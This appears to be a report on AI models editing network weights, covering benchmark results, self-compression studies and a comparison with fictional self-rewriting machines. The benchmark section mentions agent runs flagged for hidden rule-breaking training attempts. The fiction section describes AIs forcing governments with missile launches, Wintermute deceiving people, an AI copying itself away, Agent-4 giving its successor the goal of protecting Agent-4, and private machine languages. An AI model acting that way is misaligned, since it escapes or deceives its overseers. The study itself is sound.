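### Answers in the weights and answers in the data

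Astra passed 1,218 of the 1,461 instances that counted. The table divides them by what determines the correct answer:

| Operation | Weights alone | Weights and stated statistics | Unseen data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compress | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 75 of 88 | 115 of 128 (90%) |
| Merge | 55 of 55 | 70 of 70 | 90 of 108 | 215 of 233 (92%) |
| Repair | 59 of 59 | none | 25 of 79 | 84 of 138 (61%) |
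| All ten operations | 448 of 448 | 256 of 271 | 514 of 742 | 1,218 of 1,461 (83%) |

In the first column, Astra can calculate the exact answer from the weights and the task description. In the second, the task also includes some statistical facts, such as that the inputs follow a normal distribution. In the third, the hidden test uses real data, usually photographs, that Astra doesn't get.

The contrast is clearest for repair. In one task, Astra had to restore 4 to 9 hidden units that had been overwritten with wrong values. Reordering the original network's inputs in certain ways doesn't change its output, so its units come in matching groups. Astra found the units that fit no group and rewrote them as the missing members, passing all 34 instances. In the repair tasks with unseen data, a photo classifier had been trained further on mislabeled photos. Astra could work out a plausible correction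 from the weights, but it had no photos to measure how strong the correction should be. It relied on judgment, usually made the correction too weak, and never ran a repaired network before submitting it.

Of Astra's 243 failures, 241 were on instances with weights learned from data, and the other two were on a task that supplied no weights. Every task that supplies weights and tests on unseen data uses learned weights, so the benchmark cannot fully separate the difficulty of learned weights from that of unseen data. But unseen data seems to be the larger problem, because Astra failed 31% of the instances with learned weights when the answer depended on unseen data and only 6% when it did not.

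### A merge that worked and one that failed

In one merging task, two classifiers share an encoder, which turns a photograph into 128 numbers called features. Each classifier then has its own "head" of 128 hidden units that scores six to nine breeds of cats and dogs. Astra had to replace both heads with one much smaller head, without seeing a photograph. The hidden units are ReLUs, which pass on a positive input and output 0 otherwise. Astra went through these steps:

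1. It noticed that the features can never be negative.
2. It found that about 110 of the 128 units in each head have no negative weights or biases. Their input is therefore never negative, and they always pass it on unchanged.
3. It combined these units. Suppose two of them compute max(0, 2x + y) and max(0, x + 3y), and the next layer adds the results. If x and y are never negative, the sum is always 3x + 4y, which one unit can compute. For a head that scores eight breeds, nine units can replace all 110.
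4. It copied the remaining units. In the tightest version, the merged head had 52 units instead of 256.

All 70 instances passed. In most versions of the task, Astra was told that some units had non-negative weights, but it had to work out how to use this. The result holds for every possible photograph, so Astra did not need photographs to test it.

The other merging task graded on photographs went much worse, with 20 passes in 38 instances. It starts from two specialist classifiers, each made by training the last three layers of the same base network on eight more breeds. Only half of the retrained units in each specialist do useful work, so a single network has room for the useful units of both. In harder versions, extra training has made the idle units react to artificial images. Astra typically failed as follows:

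1. It made its own test images and measured which units responded. The idle units looked important.
2. It could not tell the two halves apart, so it tried to squeeze both specialists into one network. It assumed that some ReLUs always pass on their input, and combined them as in the successful merge.
3. It tested the result on the same artificial images. One merged network gave the right answer on all 36 of them but had lost 13 points of accuracy on photographs.

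The assumption was wrong because a ReLU outputs 0 when a unit's input is −2, but the combined version, without the ReLU, contributes −2. In one failed merge, all 83 combined units received negative inputs on real photographs. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani restored those ReLUs, which turned losses of 13.3 and 7.0 points on the two groups of breeds into small gains.

Astra passed only 12 of the 30 attempts with misleading idle units. Two rules of 15 and 30 lines, which keep the units that retraining changed most, solve 29 of the 30. The weights therefore contained enough information to solve the task, and Astra's difficulty was choosing a method and checking its assumptions.

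Compression followed a similar pattern. Astra cut a photo classifier's last convolutional layer from 128 channels to between 12 and 28, and passed all 50 instances. The network had stored each channel's average and variance during training, and Astra used them to estimate which channels could be combined. But when it compressed part of a network for handwritten digits to the smallest size, it passed only 1 of 8 instances. It had designed and tested its answer on the same 64 images, and the error on new digits was 3 to 20 times as large.

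### Newer and open-weight models

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani gave seven other models 30 instances from ten tasks, choosing those on which Astra had done worst. Astra had passed 43% of them. Its successor, Astra 6.2, passed 97%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 76%, Gemini 4 Neon with 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 57%. Three open-weight models passed 20% or less. Astra 6.2 passed 14 of the 15 instances that used unseen photographs, up from one for Astra.

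Choosing Astra's worst instances exaggerates the improvement, since some of its failures may have been bad luck. Astra passed 59% of all instances of the same ten tasks, which is a fairer comparison with 97%, though the gap is still large. The low results for open-weight models are less certain, because one of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, could not follow the required reply format.

### WeightBench

*WeightBench* has 42 tasks, on networks that range from control programs with 2,000 weights to language models with 7 billion. It gives partial credit instead of a pass or fail:

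score = gain × e^(−2.23 × damage) × (1 − 0.1 × edit size) × (1 − 0.1 × runs used)

The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved, and the damage is the drop in the edited network's other abilities. Edit size and runs used are measured as shares of what the task allows. If an edit achieves 60% of the possible improvement, lowers the network's other abilities by 10 points, and uses half of the edit limit and all of the runs, it scores 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.41. An edit over the size limit scores 0.

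These are the average scores:

| Kind of task | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read weights (10 tasks) | 0.671 | 0.656 | 0.744 | 0.470 | 0.928 |
| Repair (13) | 0.300 | 0.381 | 0.404 | 0.187 | 0.571 |
| Recognize impossible edits (5) | 0.491 | 0.500 | 0.492 | 0.181 | 0.260 |
| Write a network (6) | 0.369 | 0.569 | 0.829 | 0.000 | 0.863 |
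| Compress (8) | 0.177 | 0.225 | 0.207 | 0.238 | 0.220 |

GPT-6.1 Sol attempted only 9 of the 13 repair tasks, so its score there is not directly comparable.

The best models did well at writing small networks from scratch without running them, including networks that play video games. This agrees with Astra's success at turning game rules into weights. The Claude models did no better than guessing at telling impossible edits from hard ones. For example, an edit can stop a repetition loop that hides a skill the model already has, but the benchmark treats adding knowledge the model never learned as impossible.

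In the repair track, the models missed better edits that were available. In *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (Yao, 2026), a fixed program that calculates edits with linear algebra scored 0.373 on the repetition-loop tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.284.

The Claude models had two runs per task and the others had one. An automatic audit flagged 39 of the 312 runs, including 13 of DeepSeek's 42, for possible rule-breaking, such as hidden attempts at training. Nobody had reviewed the flagged runs when the results appeared, and each counted as 0, so the true scores could be higher. The small differences between models in compression therefore mean little, but all five scored low.

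### Why the results on compression differ

The 90% pass rate on WEBench and the score of about 0.2 on WeightBench are not on the same scale. In WEBench, the pruned classifier passes if its accuracy falls by no more than 5 points, after allowing for chance. The same result could lose marks in WeightBench for damage or the size of the edit. WEBench also doesn't count failures on instances without a demonstrated solution. For half of WeightBench's 42 tasks, the reference solution used something the models did not have, such as gradient descent on sample prompts, so some of these tasks may have no good solution under the rules. The benchmarks also tested different models, and WeightBench did not include Astra.

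The resources available to the models probably matter more. WeightBench's compression tasks allow no calibration data, whereas in WEBench Astra had up to 50 runs and sometimes sample images. Astra's best pruning results relied on averages stored in the network. The method failed in all 39 attempts where Astra had to invent those averages or carry its estimates through many layers. Language models usually have many layers and a type of normalization that stores no such averages, so this method would not easily transfer to them.

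Models can compress a small network fairly well by reasoning alone. In *Can a Frontier LLM Repair a Quantized Network by Tool-Free Weight-Space Programming?*, Urban (2026) gave Claude models the 20,280 weights of an image classifier as text. Rounding the weights to 4 bits had lowered the classifier's accuracy from 81.4% to 60.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 raised it to 77.95% by changing 1,364 of the rounded weights, without using code, seeing images or running the network.

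Neighboring pixels tend to be similar, so rounding errors in neighboring weights add up. Opus therefore rounded some weights in the opposite direction to make the errors mostly cancel. For example, if three weights are too high by 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 steps, the total error is 1.1. Rounding one of the first two down instead of up changes its error to −0.6 and the total to 0.1. Opus applied this rule to nearly all of the network's 2,200 small filters. A short program that applies the same rule in milliseconds reached 77.8%, while methods that use 1,024 sample images reached 80.7%.

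Opus looked for this correction only after Urban told it that rounding had done serious damage. When given only the original weights and a request to quantize them, it used ordinary rounding and reached 60.6%.

### A large model asked to compress itself

A large language model's weights are learned, and whether a compressed version is good enough depends on how well it handles new text. Self-compression is therefore the kind of task that was hardest for Astra. Exact simplifications like the successful merge would be safe, but a trained language model probably has few parts that are provably redundant. Rounding the weights by hand would also be hopeless, since a model with 27 billion weights has over a million times as many as Urban's classifier.

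A model is much more likely to succeed if it can run a copy of itself. In *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?*, Moreira and Lumburovska (2026) tested agents on editing language models with 360 million to 1.7 billion weights. On 14 editing tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 25.4 out of 100 when it couldn't run the model it was editing and 74.7 when it could. On four other tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14.6 when it had to design the edit by reasoning, with at most 10 runs for checks, and 69.0 when it could try out many edits in 50 runs. There was only one attempt at each task, but the differences are large.

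A language model can also write its own calibration texts, which most image classifiers cannot do. It would need to set some texts aside for the final test to avoid Astra's mistake with the digits. With a graphics processor, it could test complete compressed versions of itself, as the agents in Zhong and colleagues' study could with other models.

A model with access to its own weights would still need to be a capable engineer. Anyone can give an open-weight model a copy of its own weights, but such models are currently much worse at this kind of work. In Moreira and Lumburovska's benchmark, the best open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 7.5 out of 100 overall, compared with 51.0 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Another, MiniMax-M2.7, edited the network in 98% of its runs, but 84% of its edits scored 0.

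## Self-rewriting machines in fiction compared with real methods

Fictional machines were rewriting, shrinking and fusing themselves decades before a language model edited its own weights. Well-known examples include D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), the television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) and Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013). *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a forecast from 2025 written as a story. The table puts the report's usual three questions to each of them and adds the nearest real method:

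| Work | What changes | Who writes the change | Who decides | Nearest real method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossus* | Two defense computers fuse | The computers | The computers, by force | Exchanging messages, or distillation |
| *Neuromancer* | Two halves of a planned AI unite | The AI's designers, presumably | A person with the password | Merging related models |
| *Person of Interest* | An AI shrinks to fit a briefcase | A compression program given to its allies | The AI and its human allies | Lossless compression, quantization |
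| *Her* | Operating systems leave their hardware | A group of operating systems | The same group | AI-written code |
| *AI 2027* | Weights become readable code | The AI | The AI, then a committee | Weight-space programming |

### Colossus and Guardian

In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, Colossus, the computer that controls the American nuclear missiles, detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks for a link. The two computers start by exchanging simple arithmetic, such as 2 × 1 = 2, but soon reach mathematics that nobody can follow and communicate in their own protocol. When the two governments cut the link, each computer launches a missile to force them to restore it. Colossus later announces that it has fused with Guardian.

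The film doesn't explain how the computers fuse. For most of the story, they only exchange messages, which real AI agents routinely do without any change to their weights. That would explain why they want the link back so badly after it is cut. If they had merged into one set of weights, with a copy at each site, both copies would have kept working without the link.

A private machine language is also plausible. *AI 2027* describes "neuralese", in which a model passes hidden states back to itself instead of words. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 16.6 bits, while a hidden state consists of thousands of numbers, so neuralese could carry over 1,000 times as much information. Researchers at Meta tried a version of this in 2024. But two unrelated systems would first have to learn what each other's numbers mean, which would probably take training.

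Merging Colossus and Guardian would be much harder in reality. Rival engineers built the two computers in secret, so their networks would be very unlikely to have the same shape, and their weights could not be averaged. Even when two networks have the same shape and compute the same function, averaging their weights can produce a network that always outputs 0. The realistic option would be to distill both into a third model, which needs many examples, a long training run and tests. The two original computers would still exist afterwards, whereas in the film a single voice speaks for both. The ending is more realistic, since Colossus orders people to build a larger computer, on Crete in the film and on the Isle of Wight in the novel.

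### Wintermute and Neuromancer

In Gibson's novel, a wealthy family has planned a superintelligence in two halves, Wintermute and Neuromancer. Wintermute's programming makes it seek to merge with Neuromancer, but the law restricts AIs and it cannot complete the merger alone. It recruits a team of criminals, who use a military virus to get through Neuromancer's defenses and pressure a family member into saying a password. The two halves then merge into a mind that spans the world's computer network.

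Gibson later wrote that he had known almost nothing about the technology, and the novel gives no technical account of the union of its two AIs. Its premise is still sounder than that of *Colossus*, because merging works best for models with a common ancestor, and two halves of one design might have one. The halves might also have been built to fit together, in which case connecting them would not require averaging their weights.

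The size of the gain from Wintermute's merger is less believable. In Hitit and colleagues' tests, even the best merging method generally gained less than 1% on average, and Cohere's merged model needed further training to repair its flaws. The fictional merger works on the first attempt, and Wintermute does no testing.

The novel *Neuromancer* is more accurate about permission. The AI Wintermute can plan, hire people and deceive them, but it cannot authorize its own merger with another AI. A real model, however capable, also needs somebody to give it access to its weight files and the servers it runs on.

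In William Gibson's novel Neuromancer, it is unclear whether the AIs Wintermute and Neuromancer survive as individuals after they merge. The merged AI speaks as a single mind, but near the end the hero glimpses Neuromancer as a separate figure. After a real merge, both original models would remain as files until someone deleted them.

The Dixie Flatline, a minor character in *Neuromancer*, is closer to today's language models than either of the novel's AIs. It is a recording of a dead hacker's mind on a read-only chip. It can talk and give expert advice, but it remembers earlier conversations only after the hero connects it to a separate memory. A model with frozen weights and a scaffold that saves notes works in much the same way.

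### The Machine in a briefcase

The Machine in *Person of Interest* is a surveillance AI that has spread through the electrical grid. At the end of the fourth season, a rival AI called Samaritan cuts the power to destroy it. The Machine guides its allies to a compression algorithm and memory chips, and they download its core into a briefcase just before a power surge destroys the computers. In the next episode, its creator, Harold Finch, unpacks it on 300 PlayStation 3 consoles cooled with liquid nitrogen.

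Fitting the Machine into a briefcase is the easy part. The series doesn't say how large the Machine is, but *AI 2027* assumes that a leading model's weights take up about 3 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. In that scenario, Chinese spies copy such a model out of a data center in under two hours, without shrinking it first. The computers that run a model take up far more space than the drive that stores its weights because they have to serve many users quickly.

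The main problem is the consoles' memory. Each has 512 megabytes, so 300 of them have about 150 gigabytes. A 3-terabyte model would have to shrink by a factor of 20 to fit, from 16 bits per weight to 0.8. Lossless compression saves only about 30%, and a file that has to be unpacked before use saves no memory while the model is running. Even at 4 bits per weight, the consoles could hold only 300 billion of the original 1.5 trillion weights.

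Finch would therefore have to both remove most of the Machine's weights and round the rest, then retrain it to recover some of what it lost. Nvidia needed 128 data-center processors and about 64 hours to prune Nemotron 3.5 Bolt and do the first retraining, and that removed only 38% of its weights. The compressed Machine would probably still reason fairly well but would have lost many facts, which would make it less useful for surveillance. In the series, the restored Machine at first mixes up people's faces, but a fire had damaged the chips, so the compression itself may have been lossless.

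The rescue also depends on the Machine existing in only one copy. Copying a real model leaves the original intact, and its developers would normally have backups. If several copies were running, it would be hard to say which one was the Machine.

A flashback in the same episode is closer to how chatbots work. Finch, worried about what the Machine might become, makes it delete its memories every midnight. Afterwards it says hello and asks whether he is its administrator. Its program is unchanged, but it has no record of him, much as a model with fixed weights and no saved notes starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones.

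### Samantha's upgrade

In *Her*, a man named Theodore falls in love with Samantha, his computer's operating system. One day his device displays "Operating System Not Found". When Samantha comes back, she explains that she shut down for an update. She and other operating systems had written an upgrade that lets them "move past matter as our processing platform".

No real method does that, because every computation needs a physical device. The rest of the scene resembles ordinary practice. AI systems now write much of the code at the companies that develop them, and a service may go offline briefly while a new version replaces the old one. Samantha had emailed Theodore about her update. The scene shows no sign of a trial, though. A real company would test an upgrade on a few copies before giving it to every user, and would keep the old version in case something went wrong.

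Theodore then learns that Samantha is talking to 8,316 others at the same time and is in love with 641 of them. Chatbots also routinely hold thousands of conversations at once, since many instances can run from the same weights. But Samantha is one person who takes part in all of her conversations and changes as a result. Separate instances of a chatbot can't access each other's conversations unless the scaffold shares notes between them, and the weights stay the same.

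Samantha remains recognizably herself after the update. Some time earlier, she had told Theodore that she was changing faster and found this a little unsettling. In the end, all the operating systems leave. Theodore's loss is much like that of people who have grown attached to a chatbot when a company replaces it.

The operating systems also create a version of the philosopher Alan Watts, who died in the 1970s, from his writings and everything else they know about him. The nearest real method is fine-tuning a model on one author's work. This can imitate a style well, but one person's books are a tiny amount of data compared with what a language model learns from. Most of the intelligence of the film's "hyper-intelligent" Watts would have to come from the model the operating systems started with.

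### Agent-4 and its successor

*AI 2027* goes into far more technical detail than the other four works. By September 2027 in the story, a company called OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of an AI researcher, Agent-4, at about 50 times human speed. Agent-4's task is to design its successor, Agent-5. In November it comes to understand how its own network works and rewrites much of its weights as readable, though very long, program code. The co-authors suggest how this might happen:

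1. Agent-4 runs huge numbers of experiments on tiny networks to find out how they work.
2. It replaces those networks with efficient algorithms that it understands.
3. It works out which of its techniques still work on larger networks, and improves them.
4. It applies them to itself.

They give two reasons why the rewritten version would be more capable. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it can get stuck at a design that only a larger change would improve. Networks also tend to learn many narrow rules where one general method would do better. For instance, language models are much worse at arithmetic than a calculator, and someone who understood their weights could build an exact calculator into them.

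The first two steps have begun, since Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could both translate a small game-playing network back into a program. But Astra had written that network like a program. Astra mostly missed the rules when given networks that Goworek and colleagues had trained on unfamiliar games.

Astra's attempt at recognizing handwritten digits is a more serious problem for the scenario. The networks it wrote from general knowledge recognized only about half, far fewer than a trained network does. Arithmetic has a short exact method, whereas recognizing a badly written 7 depends on many small regularities in the data. If most of a language model's knowledge consists of such regularities, rewriting it as code may produce something just as hard to understand as the weights. The co-authors might reply that Agent-4 is far more capable than Astra and, unlike Astra with the digits, has trained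 weights to work from.

In the scenario AI 2027, the need for computing power and testing limits how fast AI research advances. In June 2027, OpenBrain spends 25% of its computing power on experiments and only 6% on running 250,000 copies of Agent-3, the model before Agent-4. The huge number of Agent-4 copies later speeds up the search for better algorithms by only about 50 times, because there aren't enough processors to test all their ideas. Agent-3-mini, a smaller version of Agent-3, costs a tenth as much but is less capable.

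The boldest part of *AI 2027* is its pace. In the scenario, Agent-3 alone quadruples the speed of algorithmic progress in March 2027. By comparison, METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Not all of the co-authors of *AI 2027* expected events to move as fast as the scenario describes. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by co-author Scott Alexander, suggests reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. In July 2025, the team pushed its median forecast back by a year and a half.

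Agent-4 doesn't assume that its successor, Agent-5, will be the same individual or share its goals. Agent-4 has many conflicting drives and cannot easily tell which are its real goals and which are only habits. It therefore gives Agent-5 a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-4 faces a practical version of a problem that also arises in theoretical work on the Gödel machine, which is how a system can trust its successor.

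The scenario also has two AIs unite, Agent-5 and its Chinese rival, but they jointly design a new system, Consensus-1, instead of merging their weights. Consensus-1 replaces both originals under international monitoring. This approach avoids the problem of combining unrelated weights but requires training a new model.

### Four recurring assumptions

**The idea that a machine can read itself** was false for language models until recently and is now partly true. A model can't sense its own weights, and *AI 2027* compares this to people not being born understanding neuroscience. But a model can study its weight files with a program, as an engineer would. Fan and colleagues tested a 27-billion-parameter model that found a badly damaged matrix in a copy of itself this way. It filled the repaired rows with new values of its own, because it never read the undamaged originals. Finding a crude fault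 falls far short of Agent-4's complete understanding of its own mind.

The least realistic assumption in most stories about self-rewriting machines is that a rewrite needs no trials. Some small networks can be changed this way, such as the car controller that Astra repaired without running it. Changes to a large language model do need trials, because their effects depend on text the model has not yet seen. Fan and colleagues' model withdrew in five of eight sessions, and a smaller model that submitted a bad edit could no longer solve any problems. Of these stories, only *AI 2027* shows a machine trying a change on a copy of itself first, although being able to do so is one of the main advantages software has over a brain.

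The lossless compression seen in fiction is nearly achievable with good methods at 4 bits per weight, but shrinking a model much further makes it lose abilities, usually starting with its knowledge of facts. A story in which an AI escapes onto a laptop would be believable if the AI arrived with large gaps in its knowledge and was noticeably worse at long tasks.

Merging related specialist models rarely produces a large jump in ability, and averaging unrelated models generally fails. Keeping the models separate and letting them exchange messages is easier, loses nothing, and can be undone. In fiction, merging two minds usually produces a more powerful one, and communication is a first step towards it.

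Direct weight edits are the closest that real methods have come to fiction. Until November 2026, a machine that could study its own mind, find what was holding it back and change it in a single session was science fiction. The sessions that produced Fan and colleagues' largest gains each took a few hours on one graphics processor. The result was much less dramatic than in the stories, since the edited model mainly got stuck less often. The model doing the editing stayed the same because it edited a copy.

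### When a chatbot says it has rewritten itself

A chatbot asked to improve its own code or merge with another company's model may reply that it has rewritten its core algorithms, or that the merge is complete and it can feel the difference. That reply is only text, so it is not evidence that anything has changed.

When a user asks a language model for a self-rewriting machine, the reply often sounds like science fiction because the model learned from huge amounts of text, including stories about self-improving machines. *AI 2027* suggests that a language model has a flexible ability to simulate the author of any text, and that this explains why ideas from science fiction turn up in the behavior of real AI systems. The user's request resembles the opening of a familiar story, which the model then continues.

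A chatbot may behave differently after claiming to have upgraded itself. The claim is now part of the conversation, so the chatbot may write in a grander style or give longer answers, as an upgraded machine in a story would. This effect depends on the prompt, so it disappears in a new conversation unless the product has saved a note about the supposed upgrade.

Models' reports about themselves are unreliable even when nobody is asking for a story. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that one part of the network estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned that explanation from text written by people, and it could not observe what its own network had done.

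Models that can edit their weights make similar mistakes. The smallest model tested by Fan and colleagues did not treat its weights as something it could change, even in a session that gave it access to them. The model that Ling and colleagues tested made a successful edit, but the explanation it produced was an unrelated sentence about the price of a chair. A chatbot's confident explanation is therefore weak evidence that it can or cannot modify itself.

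A coding agent with the right permissions can make lasting changes by editing its own scaffold, saving notes or starting a training job, and the scaffold's log will then contain the commands it ran. Anyone with access to the weight file can also compute its checksum, a short code calculated from the whole file, before and after a supposed change. Matching checksums show that the weights are the same. If the file has changed, a test on held-out problems is needed to find out whether the model has improved. Users of a commercial chatbot usually can't see the log or the file, so the best they can do is ask it the same questions in new conversations, several times each because its answers also vary by chance.
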